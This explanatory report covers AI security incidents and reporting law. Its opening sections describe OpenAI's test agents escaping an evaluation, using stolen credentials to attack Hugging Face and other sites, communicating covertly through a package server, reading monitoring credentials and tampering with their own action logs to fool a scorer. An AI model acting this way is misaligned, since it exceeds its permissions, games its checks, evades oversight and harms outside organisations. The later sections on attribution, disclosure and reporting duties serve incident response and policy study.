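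The investigators also found that the agents had stored files in an account with another company, which the report calls Organization 1. On 20 July, the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from this account and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials in its response to the intrusion. OpenAI had wanted help revoking the credentials and realised from the reply that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

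Hugging Face then supplied two more matches from its evidence, the hostname of OpenAI's software package server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day. Without the conversation on 20 July, OpenAI would have had the agents' files but no view of what had happened inside Hugging Face, and Hugging Face would have had a record of the intrusion without knowing its source.

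The three matches were not equally strong. The agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials on public web pages, where anyone else could have found them, so two unrelated attackers could have used the same credential. The key to the Organization 1 account had also been exposed publicly. The hostname was probably better evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use OpenAI's package server. OpenAI also had its own records of what its agents had done, and it admitted responsibility even though doing so was bound to damage it.

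Hugging Face later published a fuller reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the company recovered from logs the agents had left on an outside service and matched with its own platform logs. Its account of the damage therefore does not depend on OpenAI's records.

Identifying the models does depend on OpenAI's records. On 16 July, Hugging Face had suggested that the intruder was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI's records showed instead that an unreleased research model had done most of the work and that GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, had done some of it. No outside investigator could have identified the unreleased model by comparing its behaviour with that of public models.

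OpenAI says that nobody intended the intrusion and that it was a by-product of the models' attempts to complete their test. Three outside researchers from the evaluation group METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises examining the agents' reasons (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers as legitimate.

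This is a more specific motive than cheating on a test, and the researchers could identify it only because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. Human intruders rarely leave a comparable record. But a model's written reasoning is not always a complete account of why it acted, so the transcripts are strong evidence but not proof of what the agents were trying to do. They also can't establish how much blame OpenAI bears for how it set up and supervised the test.

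### What came out later

OpenAI's August report disclosed warnings that came well before the intrusion. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another on the package server. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

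On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the package server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and OpenAI reported a flaw in the software to its maker, JFrog. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion began the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The responders had correctly identified the evaluation behind the alert on 27 June, but they mistakenly stopped there and did not ask what else the same agents had reached.

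Outsiders found activity that OpenAI had not disclosed. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the web for unauthorised AI behaviour and found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German programming wiki. The edits ran from May through June. Fortune (2026) describes the wiki as largely dormant, which may be why nobody noticed until late August.

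Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, extended the search. He gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the agents' identifying traits, such as the odd names they gave themselves and the phrases they reused, as he explained in Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He thought the wiki might be "one island" among several and wanted to find the others. A volunteer group he belongs to has since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

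He also found earlier activity against Hugging Face itself. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report, he says OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face accounts and, from 13 May, used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like an attempt to test the network for ways in, but saw no sign that it succeeded. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said the behaviour matched what was known of the agents "to a tee", and Von Arx agreed with the attribution.

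OpenAI's August report had covered part of this. It described an agent using an exposed credential on 13 May to look for a file, and other agents using six such credentials on 26 May. OpenAI said it had no evidence connecting that use to the July intrusion. The report did not describe the probing that Wiedermann-Möller found. OpenAI told Reuters that it had disclosed the 13 May event and privately notified Hugging Face of his findings. Two people familiar with another case, on the code-sharing site RubyGems, told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' role only after Von Arx's group found it.

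The independent review did not fill this gap because it did not cover May. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues give the dates as 26 June to 13 July. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt given to the agents and all the messages OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat, whereas Hugging Face's reconstruction included code and evidence from its systems.

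A company that investigates itself decides which logs to search, which dates to cover and what to publish. Even if it is honest, it can miss things because it searches for behaviour it already knows about. In OpenAI's case, METR and Redwood found that the agents had run a large project to tamper with the records of their own actions to fool the scorer. The agents had also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for sensors belonging to its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. An investigator would therefore want a copy of the security logs that the agents could not reach, although this evidence does not show that they altered those logs.

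Hugging Face's platform logs, the wiki's edit history and the files on Organization 1's service are the best checks on OpenAI's account, because the parties that hold them did not run the agents. Readers can rely on OpenAI's account where it agrees with these records. Claims that rest mainly on OpenAI's own records, such as which models took part and how far the activity spread inside its systems, are less certain. Government investigators may be able to test them. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents.

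Outside researchers can read what agents posted on a public site but usually cannot see who was running them, so most of the newly found sites have no confirmed link to any company. The volunteers also cannot assume that every stray agent is OpenAI's, since Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

### How analysts state confidence

Intelligence agencies separate how likely a claim is from how good the evidence is. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US intelligence analysis, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. British government analysts use a similar scale, on which "likely" means 55% to 75%. Confidence is rated separately as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the sources and the reasoning. An analyst may judge that a state probably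 ordered an attack but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on a single informant. Under the US directive, analysts must not put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

Security companies often group intrusions that share tools, servers or habits under a label, without naming a culprit. Google's Mandiant, for example, gives new groups the prefix UNC, for "uncategorised", and renames them only when it knows more. Such a label means that the same people probably carried out the intrusions, but it does not establish who they are or whom they work for. Hegel's remark that the May activity resembles earlier activity by OpenAI's agents is a judgement of this kind, and the resemblance is weaker evidence than a record of the agents sending the files.

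The July case shows how separate clues combine. Suppose that on 19 July an investigator at OpenAI put the chance that the alert and the Hugging Face intrusion were the same incident at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A shared credential might be 10 times as likely if they were the same incident as if they were not, which would raise the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. If the shared hostname is 200 times as likely, the odds become 2,000 to 19, or about 99%. These figures are invented, but the method is general. The investigator can multiply in this way only if the clues are independent. Two news reports based on the same leaked log, for example, count as one clue.

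Clues are less reliable because attackers can plant false flags, evidence meant to make someone else look responsible. In 2018, malware disrupted computer systems at the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of the malware file matched a tool used by North Korean hackers, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that the attacker had forged the match. In 2020, the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one. An investigator should consider how much effort each clue would take to fake. Copying a name or phrase takes almost none, but to fake the shared hostname, a forger would have had to know it and use it during the intrusion.

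Now that researchers have published the names and phrases the agents left on public sites, a prankster could easily copy them in posts on another wiki. Posts that a site's own records date to before the publication are much better evidence, because a forger could not yet have known what to imitate. An investigator should save those records before anyone edits or deletes the pages.

Criminals sometimes claim attacks they did not carry out, since a famous victim makes it easier to extort the next one. In the Mercor case, observers linked the poisoned library to one group while another claimed the breach. Both accounts could be right, because people who steal credentials often sell them to others. The victim can test a claim by asking for a sample and checking whether it contains anything that was never public. A canary planted in only one dataset is ideal for this, although a group that bought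 the data from the thief could also produce it.

A wrong attribution may lead a customer to drop an honest supplier, or a government to sanction the wrong company. An organisation can act before it is sure if the action fits the evidence. It needs very little proof to revoke a credential, more to suspend a contractor while it investigates, and much more to accuse someone in public. Any statement it makes should say what it has established and on what evidence, so that readers don't mistake "the files came through this account" for "this company attacked us".

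### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued advisory AA26-251A, accusing Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American AI models on an industrial scale. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the copying had gone on since at least late 2024 and that its targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

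The accusation was not new. Just Security recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek take large volumes of data through OpenAI's service, and that a White House adviser later spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. That averages only about 670 exchanges per account, so the case depends on evidence linking the accounts to one another and to the laboratories.

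ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that, according to the advisory, the companies sent requests through cloud platforms and resellers to hide their origin, and used a grey market of go-between services known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. CyberScoop puts the alleged volume at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. The advisory also lists signs for providers to look for, such as accounts with far more usage than their subscription would suggest.

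These details help a provider recognise copying, but they are much less useful to an outsider trying to check who did it. A transfer station hides its customers by design, so a provider may see only the reseller's account. To connect that account with, say, Alibaba, someone would need payment records, the reseller's own logs, intelligence sources or distinctive answers that reappear in Alibaba's models. The providers hold much of this evidence, and they compete with the companies they accuse. The agencies can draw on other sources, but publishing them could reveal how they collect intelligence.

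The advisory makes its most cautious claim about the Chinese state. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes it as saying the activity took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". If the agencies used "likely" as the intelligence directive defines it, they put the probability at 55% to 80%. Claiming awareness is also much weaker than claiming direction, since a government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered it.

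China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry. It also said that distillation is common practice among AI companies worldwide, including American ones, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry said that China's progress came from its own technological strength. Distillation is an ordinary technique, but the American complaint is about access gained through false accounts and in breach of the providers' terms. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP.

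Accurate attribution matters because governments and AI providers may act on it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and export restrictions would be "on the table" for Chinese firms whose covert distillation amounted to intellectual property theft. The advisory also recommends that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make those answers less useful for training. A provider that misidentified an account would give worse answers to an honest customer, who would have no easy way of finding out.

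## Who has to report, to whom and by when

An organisation usually has to report a compromise before it knows who carried it out. Legal deadlines run from when it becomes aware of the incident or, under some rules, from when it decides the incident is serious. None of the main European or American deadlines depends on identifying the attacker, so a company that waits until it can name the attacker will probably report late.

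Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company has 72 hours to report a breach after becoming "aware" of it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, interprets "aware" as being reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The company may investigate briefly to find out whether a breach happened. It gets no extra time to learn how the intruder got in, but it can send those details later.

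Companies listed in the United States must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

### The rules as of December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | To whom | How fast |
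|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | The organisation that decides how personal data is used | Awareness of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours where feasible; affected people without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
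| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Developers that signed it | Awareness that their model was involved in a serious incident | The same | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Awareness of a serious incident with a proven or reasonably likely link to the system | The market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or widespread infringement |
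| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud services | Awareness of a significant incident | The national incident response team or authority | Warning in 24 hours, notice in 72, final report a month later |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Awareness of a flaw that attackers are using, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security | The national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours, notice in 72, then a final report |
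| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Discovery of a critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | A finding, or reasonable belief, that such an incident has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | Reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
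| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Companies listed in the United States | The company's decision that a cybersecurity incident is material | The public, through an SEC filing | Four business days |
| CIRCIA | Organisations in critical infrastructure | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred, or a ransom payment | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 72 hours; 24 after a ransom payment |
| California's data breach law | Businesses holding certain personal data about Californians | Discovery of the breach | The people affected, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | 30 days; the attorney general 15 days after that notice |

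All three state AI laws define a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that, so it covers more developers. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the three state laws also require the developer to tell the appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Some of these rules do not bind anyone yet. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but lawyers disagree about when its incident reporting rules start. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives January 2028, while the law firm Wilson Sonsini says most of the act's provisions take effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures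 Act* supports the earlier date, because it delays the section on safety frameworks until 2028 but not the section on incidents.

CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, does not require reporting until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and moved the target to May 2026, so critical infrastructure companies should check whether the rule now applies to them. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone until December 2027 for most such systems. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026.

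In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches that put people at high risk. The current rules apply unless legislators adopt the proposal.

### Three cases tested against the rules

Most reporting rules cover the theft of a training dataset only in part, and hardly any cover a suspected backdoor in a model that a company has downloaded.

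| Rule | Stolen training data | Tampered weights, no harm | Suspected backdoor in a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, if it holds personal data and people are at risk | Only if the tampering exposed or changed personal data | Only with signs that personal data leaked |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Unlikely without serious harm | Unlikely | No |
| Code of Practice | Possibly | Probably, within 5 days | No |
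| AI Act, Article 73 | Unlikely without serious harm | No | No, though users of high-risk systems have a separate duty |
| NIS2 | If the incident is significant | If it could cause severe disruption or considerable damage | Rarely |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only if it weakens a product's security | Yes, if it could weaken the security of a product sold in the EU | Only with evidence of an attack |
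| SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 | No | No | No |
| Form 8-K | If material | If material | Unlikely |
| CIRCIA, once in force | Only if the impact is substantial | Only if the impact is substantial | Unlikely |

Whether a company must report the theft of training data depends mostly on whether the data includes personal data. A dataset of contractors' conversations with their names attached probably does. Computer-generated programming exercises probably don't, so privacy law would not require the company to report their theft, even though they may be worth far more to a competitor. NIS2 partly fills this gap. An EU regulation that applies it to cloud providers, data centres and some other digital businesses counts the theft of a company's trade secrets as a significant incident. The regulation may not cover an AI developer that does not run such a service.

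A theft of model weights may also be a notifiable breach of personal data if the model has memorised people's details and outsiders can extract them. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

Tampering with weights is harder to fit into these rules. *A new day has dawned* (Gold, 2026), a lawyer's article for Reuters Legal News, gives the example of a poisoned credit-scoring model that misjudges one demographic group. This harms people, but nobody has acquired a record in the sense breach laws usually require. The problem is greatest under American statutes, which mostly cover the acquisition of listed items such as Social Security numbers. GDPR also covers unlawful changes to personal data, so a regulator might treat a falsified credit score as a breach. A tampered model that has not yet scored anyone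 would still not be covered.

The Cyber Resilience Act goes further because it also covers events that could undermine a product's protection of important data or functions. If someone alters the model inside a desktop assistant sold in the EU, the maker may have to report it within 24 hours even if no user has been harmed. It is less clear whether a file of model weights posted on its own on a public website counts as a product, because the act defines software as computer code.

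Reporting rules mostly do not cover the third case, for good reason. Most models that a scanner flags are likely to be clean, so a duty to report every suspicion would mainly produce false accusations. The AI Act does contain one duty that applies before anyone is harmed. Under Article 26, an organisation using a high-risk system must stop using it and tell the provider and the authority if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The postponement of the other high-risk rules also applies to this duty. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to report a vulnerability they find in a component to whoever maintains it. Until then, a company that suspects a downloaded model will usually have to decide for itself whether to warn the publisher and other users.

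### Stolen or altered weights when nobody is hurt

The three state laws mention the theft and alteration of weights, which could give the impression that developers must report both. They must do so only if someone is hurt. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury".
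2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Illinois uses the same list, and so does the act published by the New York State Senate. A thief could therefore copy all the weights of a leading model without creating a duty to report in any of these states.

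The second item does not close the gap. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control. If a person steals the weights, the model has done none of these things. The theft would therefore not count, although the laws include intangible property and the weights of a leading model could plausibly be worth more than $1 billion. An incident in which a model copied its own weights to an outside server might qualify, but the developer would still have to show, or admit, a loss of more than $1 billion. New York also does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares toward that loss.

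Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its Safety and Security chapter sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights. If a signatory's weights were stolen but nobody was injured, it would have to report the theft to the EU within five days but would not have to report it to California.

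State laws require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. California also requires them to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could learn from these documents that a developer has a policy on stolen weights, but not that its weights have been stolen.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

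The best-known test of these definitions is the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at the research institute LawAI, doubt that OpenAI had any duty to report it. They first set aside the three kinds of incident that require actual harm, because nobody had been injured and the damage was limited. That leaves the fourth kind, which has three conditions.

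One condition was that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents got round its restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but Arnold and Llerena note that they might simply have used every available means of solving the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Another condition was that the incident happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception. Arnold and Llerena think it arguably did, because OpenAI had not designed the test to produce an attack on a real company.

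They consider the last condition the hardest to meet. The incident had to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a break-in with little financial damage is far less serious than 50 deaths or a loss of $1 billion. They add that the phrase gives a developer little guidance, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises that risk a little.

The outside investigators later found that the agents had tampered with records of their own actions to fool the scorer, which strengthens the case on deception but does not settle the question of catastrophic risk. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A regulator could argue instead that agents able to escape a test and attack another company unsupervised had demonstrated the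 kind of conduct that the definition lists.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the reporting test is circular. A developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether catastrophic risk has increased, until it has investigated, yet the report is supposed to give officials what they need to find this out. The report would also contain little. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of the incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. Officials would not learn from these details how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice or whether there had been earlier warnings.

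They propose that developers report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. In urgent cases, a developer could send a brief notice first and a fuller account after containing the problem. For less urgent events, they suggest periodic reports, which could combine several incidents without naming the company. They also want officials to have the power to investigate and write more detailed rules.

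### The case for a high threshold

A low reporting threshold would also have drawbacks. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis and against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. The same engineers may have to contain an intrusion and write the notice. A small state office that receives hundreds of minor reports may overlook a serious one, and its files would become a list of weaknesses useful to other attackers.

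Duties to report can also discourage testing, because a company that has to report every serious flaw it finds in its own model may look less hard. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this incentive and suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid a report by skipping the assessment. Gold warns that notifying too readily can cause public alarm and lawsuits, while notifying too rarely can lead to penalties if the incident comes out later.

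These arguments are stronger for some events than for others. A rule covering every suspicious output would produce more reports than an office could handle. Theft of a frontier model's weights cannot be undone, but it should be rare and is fairly easy to define, so a short confidential notice would be a small burden. Waiting for an injury would make the notice less useful, because officials would hear of the theft only after someone had used the stolen model to cause harm. Alteration needs a narrower definition, since an employee who changes a setting without permission has also modified the weights. A rule could cover deliberate changes and any unauthorised change that reaches a released model.

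California's officials cannot easily make this change themselves. Under SB 53, the state's technology department recommends annual updates to three definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but the definition of a critical safety incident is not one of them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs.

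OpenAI has also asked for amendments, proposing in August that developers monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal would cover an event like the Hugging Face intrusion, but not an outsider stealing or altering weights.

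Congress may limit the states' power to require incident reports. As of late November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has instead proposed letting stricter state rules stand.

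### Who learned what in the Mercor breach

The breach at Mercor in spring 2026 involved several organisations, each with different duties. According to The Next Web, the hacking group TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and obtained the credentials of a LiteLLM maintainer, then used them in late March to publish two malicious versions of that library. This attack was separate from the one on LiteLLM in October. The Next Web reports that the versions stayed online for about 40 minutes, while Nolan reports that they were gone within hours.

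LiteLLM is free software, which usually comes under a licence with no guarantees to users. Companies that had installed the compromised versions therefore had to learn of the attack from public warnings and check their own records. The EU's reporting rules for software makers had not yet taken effect. If the attack happened now, the company behind LiteLLM might have to warn the authorities within 24 hours, depending on whether it supplies the software in the EU as a commercial activity.

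Mercor confirmed the breach publicly by 2 April. It described itself to Nolan as "one of thousands of companies" affected, and said outside specialists were investigating and it would communicate with customers and contractors directly "as appropriate". By then, the extortion group Lapsus$ had published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. On 1 April, a woman in Hawaii had filed a class action against Mercor over the exposure of more than 40,000 people. Neither Nolan nor The Next Web gives the date on which Mercor first told each customer or contractor, so some contractors may have learned of the breach from the news before they heard from Mercor.

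Meta responded to the event by suspending its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated without pausing its projects, and Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April.

| Who | What they stood to lose | Who had a legal duty to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using LiteLLM | Passwords and keys | Probably nobody |
| AI laboratories | Training methods and datasets | Mercor, if their contracts required it |
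| Contractors and other users | Names, Social Security numbers and identity documents | Mercor, under state breach laws, if the data was taken |

Mercor's clearest duties would have been to the people whose personal data was taken. If it discovered at the end of March that someone had taken Californians' Social Security numbers, it had until the end of April to notify them. GDPR could also have applied to anyone it had recruited in the EU. The SEC's rule did not cover Mercor because it was privately owned, and SB 53 did not cover it because it does not train frontier models. Meta is publicly listed, so it would have had to file a Form 8-K if it judged the loss material to its business.

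It was uncertain which group was responsible for the Mercor breach. Lapsus$ claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of the company's data and began auctioning it, and researchers at Wiz believed Lapsus$ had recently begun working with TeamPCP. Mercor's duty to notify people whose Social Security numbers had been taken would have been the same whichever group had them.

### What a supplier's contract can add

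A contract matters most when the law requires no notice. Gold warns that many supplier agreements deal only with conventional data breaches and do not cover a compromised model component that causes harm in the customer's systems. A developer or deployer could ask its suppliers to accept terms such as these:

- The supplier gives notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, and need not wait for confirmation.
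- The duty covers datasets, labelling instructions, model weights and credentials as well as personal data.
- The supplier preserves its logs and the suspect files, and lets the customer's investigators examine them.
- The supplier imposes the same duties on its own subcontractors.
- The customer may warn its own customers and the authorities without the supplier's permission.

A supplier may object that early notices will often be wrong and that customers may cancel orders over a false alarm. The contract can partly address this by keeping the first notice confidential and by treating a temporary pause separately from termination. A small labelling firm may also struggle if 20 customers each want a different form and deadline, so customers would get better notices if they agreed on a common form and deadline.

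GDPR requires a supplier that handles personal data for a customer to report a breach "without undue delay", but it sets no number of hours. The customer's own 72-hour deadline normally starts when it hears from the supplier, so a slow supplier delays everyone else's notice. Notion received its notice 27 days after Fireworks discovered the first of its breaches in October. A contract that set a fixed number of hours would have given a customer in that position a deadline to enforce.

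### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers can also warn one another voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs channels for this. The slides from the NIST workshop list three subjects for sharing: weaknesses in models, attempts to access or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The weaknesses include data poisoning, so members could exchange details of a suspected backdoor that no law requires them to report.

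The forum is separate from mandatory reporting, and a message to its members does not satisfy any of the duties in the table. The slides recommend this separation so that sharing a warning does not accidentally create a legal duty to report. This makes companies more willing to share early and uncertain findings. The disadvantage is that non-members, such as a hospital that uses an affected model or a labelling firm like Mercor, would still depend on a developer to pass the warning on, and officials may never see it. Independent researchers who find a problem also need another way to report it.

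### A worked timeline

Suppose a company listed in New York trains a frontier model and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It also runs a cloud service and sells a desktop assistant in Europe. At 09:00 on Monday 11 January 2027, its investigators confirm that an intruder has copied the model's weights and a training dataset containing the names and passport numbers of 60,000 people, including Europeans and Californians. The intruder also put malicious code into an update of the desktop assistant. Nobody has been hurt.

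| Deadline | What the company owes |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 12 January, 09:00 | Early warnings under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Thursday 14 January, 09:00 | Notice under GDPR, and fuller notices under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Saturday 16 January | Report on the stolen weights to the EU's AI Office under the Code of Practice |
| Wednesday 20 January | Form 8-K, if the company decides on Wednesday 13 January that the incident is material |
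| Wednesday 10 February | Notice to the Californians affected |
| About 14 February | Final reports under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act |

The company should tell affected Europeans as soon as it can, because stolen passport details put them at high risk of fraud. Weekends count towards all of these deadlines except the SEC's. The SEC deadline is also a day later because Monday 18 January is a federal holiday. If the company is in critical infrastructure and CISA's rule is in force, it must also report to CISA by Thursday. The company does not have to report under the incident rules of California, New York or Illinois.

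The GDPR deadline would be earlier if the company had become aware of the breach earlier. Suppose an engineer saw logs at 17:00 on Friday 8 January that clearly showed the dataset leaving, but the company waited until Monday to call this a breach. A regulator could count the 72 hours from Friday, making the notice due at 17:00 on Monday, eight hours after the official confirmation. The company should therefore record when each person learned each fact.

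If instead the dataset had been stolen from a labelling contractor, which discovered the theft on Monday 4 January and told the company a week later, the company's 72 hours would normally start when the contractor told it. The contractor would have to explain the delay to the regulator.

The state laws could still apply. Suppose the company learns at 09:00 on Monday 1 February that someone has used the stolen weights in an attack that injured a hospital patient. Because the theft has now resulted in bodily injury, the company has to report it to New York and Illinois by 09:00 on Thursday 4 February and to California by 16 February. If the attack still threatens other patients, the company has to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. When the police identify the intruder in March, the company sends the regulators an update, but the deadlines do not change.

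## Disclosing a compromise that no patch can fix

The law rarely requires anyone to report a suspected backdoor in a downloaded model, so whoever finds one must decide whom to tell, when, and how much. The usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, which security researchers developed for software. Most of its steps assume that someone can fix the flaw.

### How the routine works for software

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the maintainer, the company or group of volunteers responsible for it. The maintainer repeats the attack to confirm the flaw, then writes and tests a fix. Meanwhile both sides keep the flaw secret under an embargo, so that attackers do not learn of it before users can protect themselves. An organisation authorised by the CVE programme to issue CVE numbers, often the maintainer itself, reserves one for the flaw. On an agreed day the maintainer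 releases the fix, and the CVE record and the researcher's account become public.

Many researchers set the embargo at 90 days and publish when it ends, with or without a fix, which gives the maintainer a reason to hurry. The 90-day length is customary. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, list an embargo as a common element of a disclosure policy but do not specify its length.

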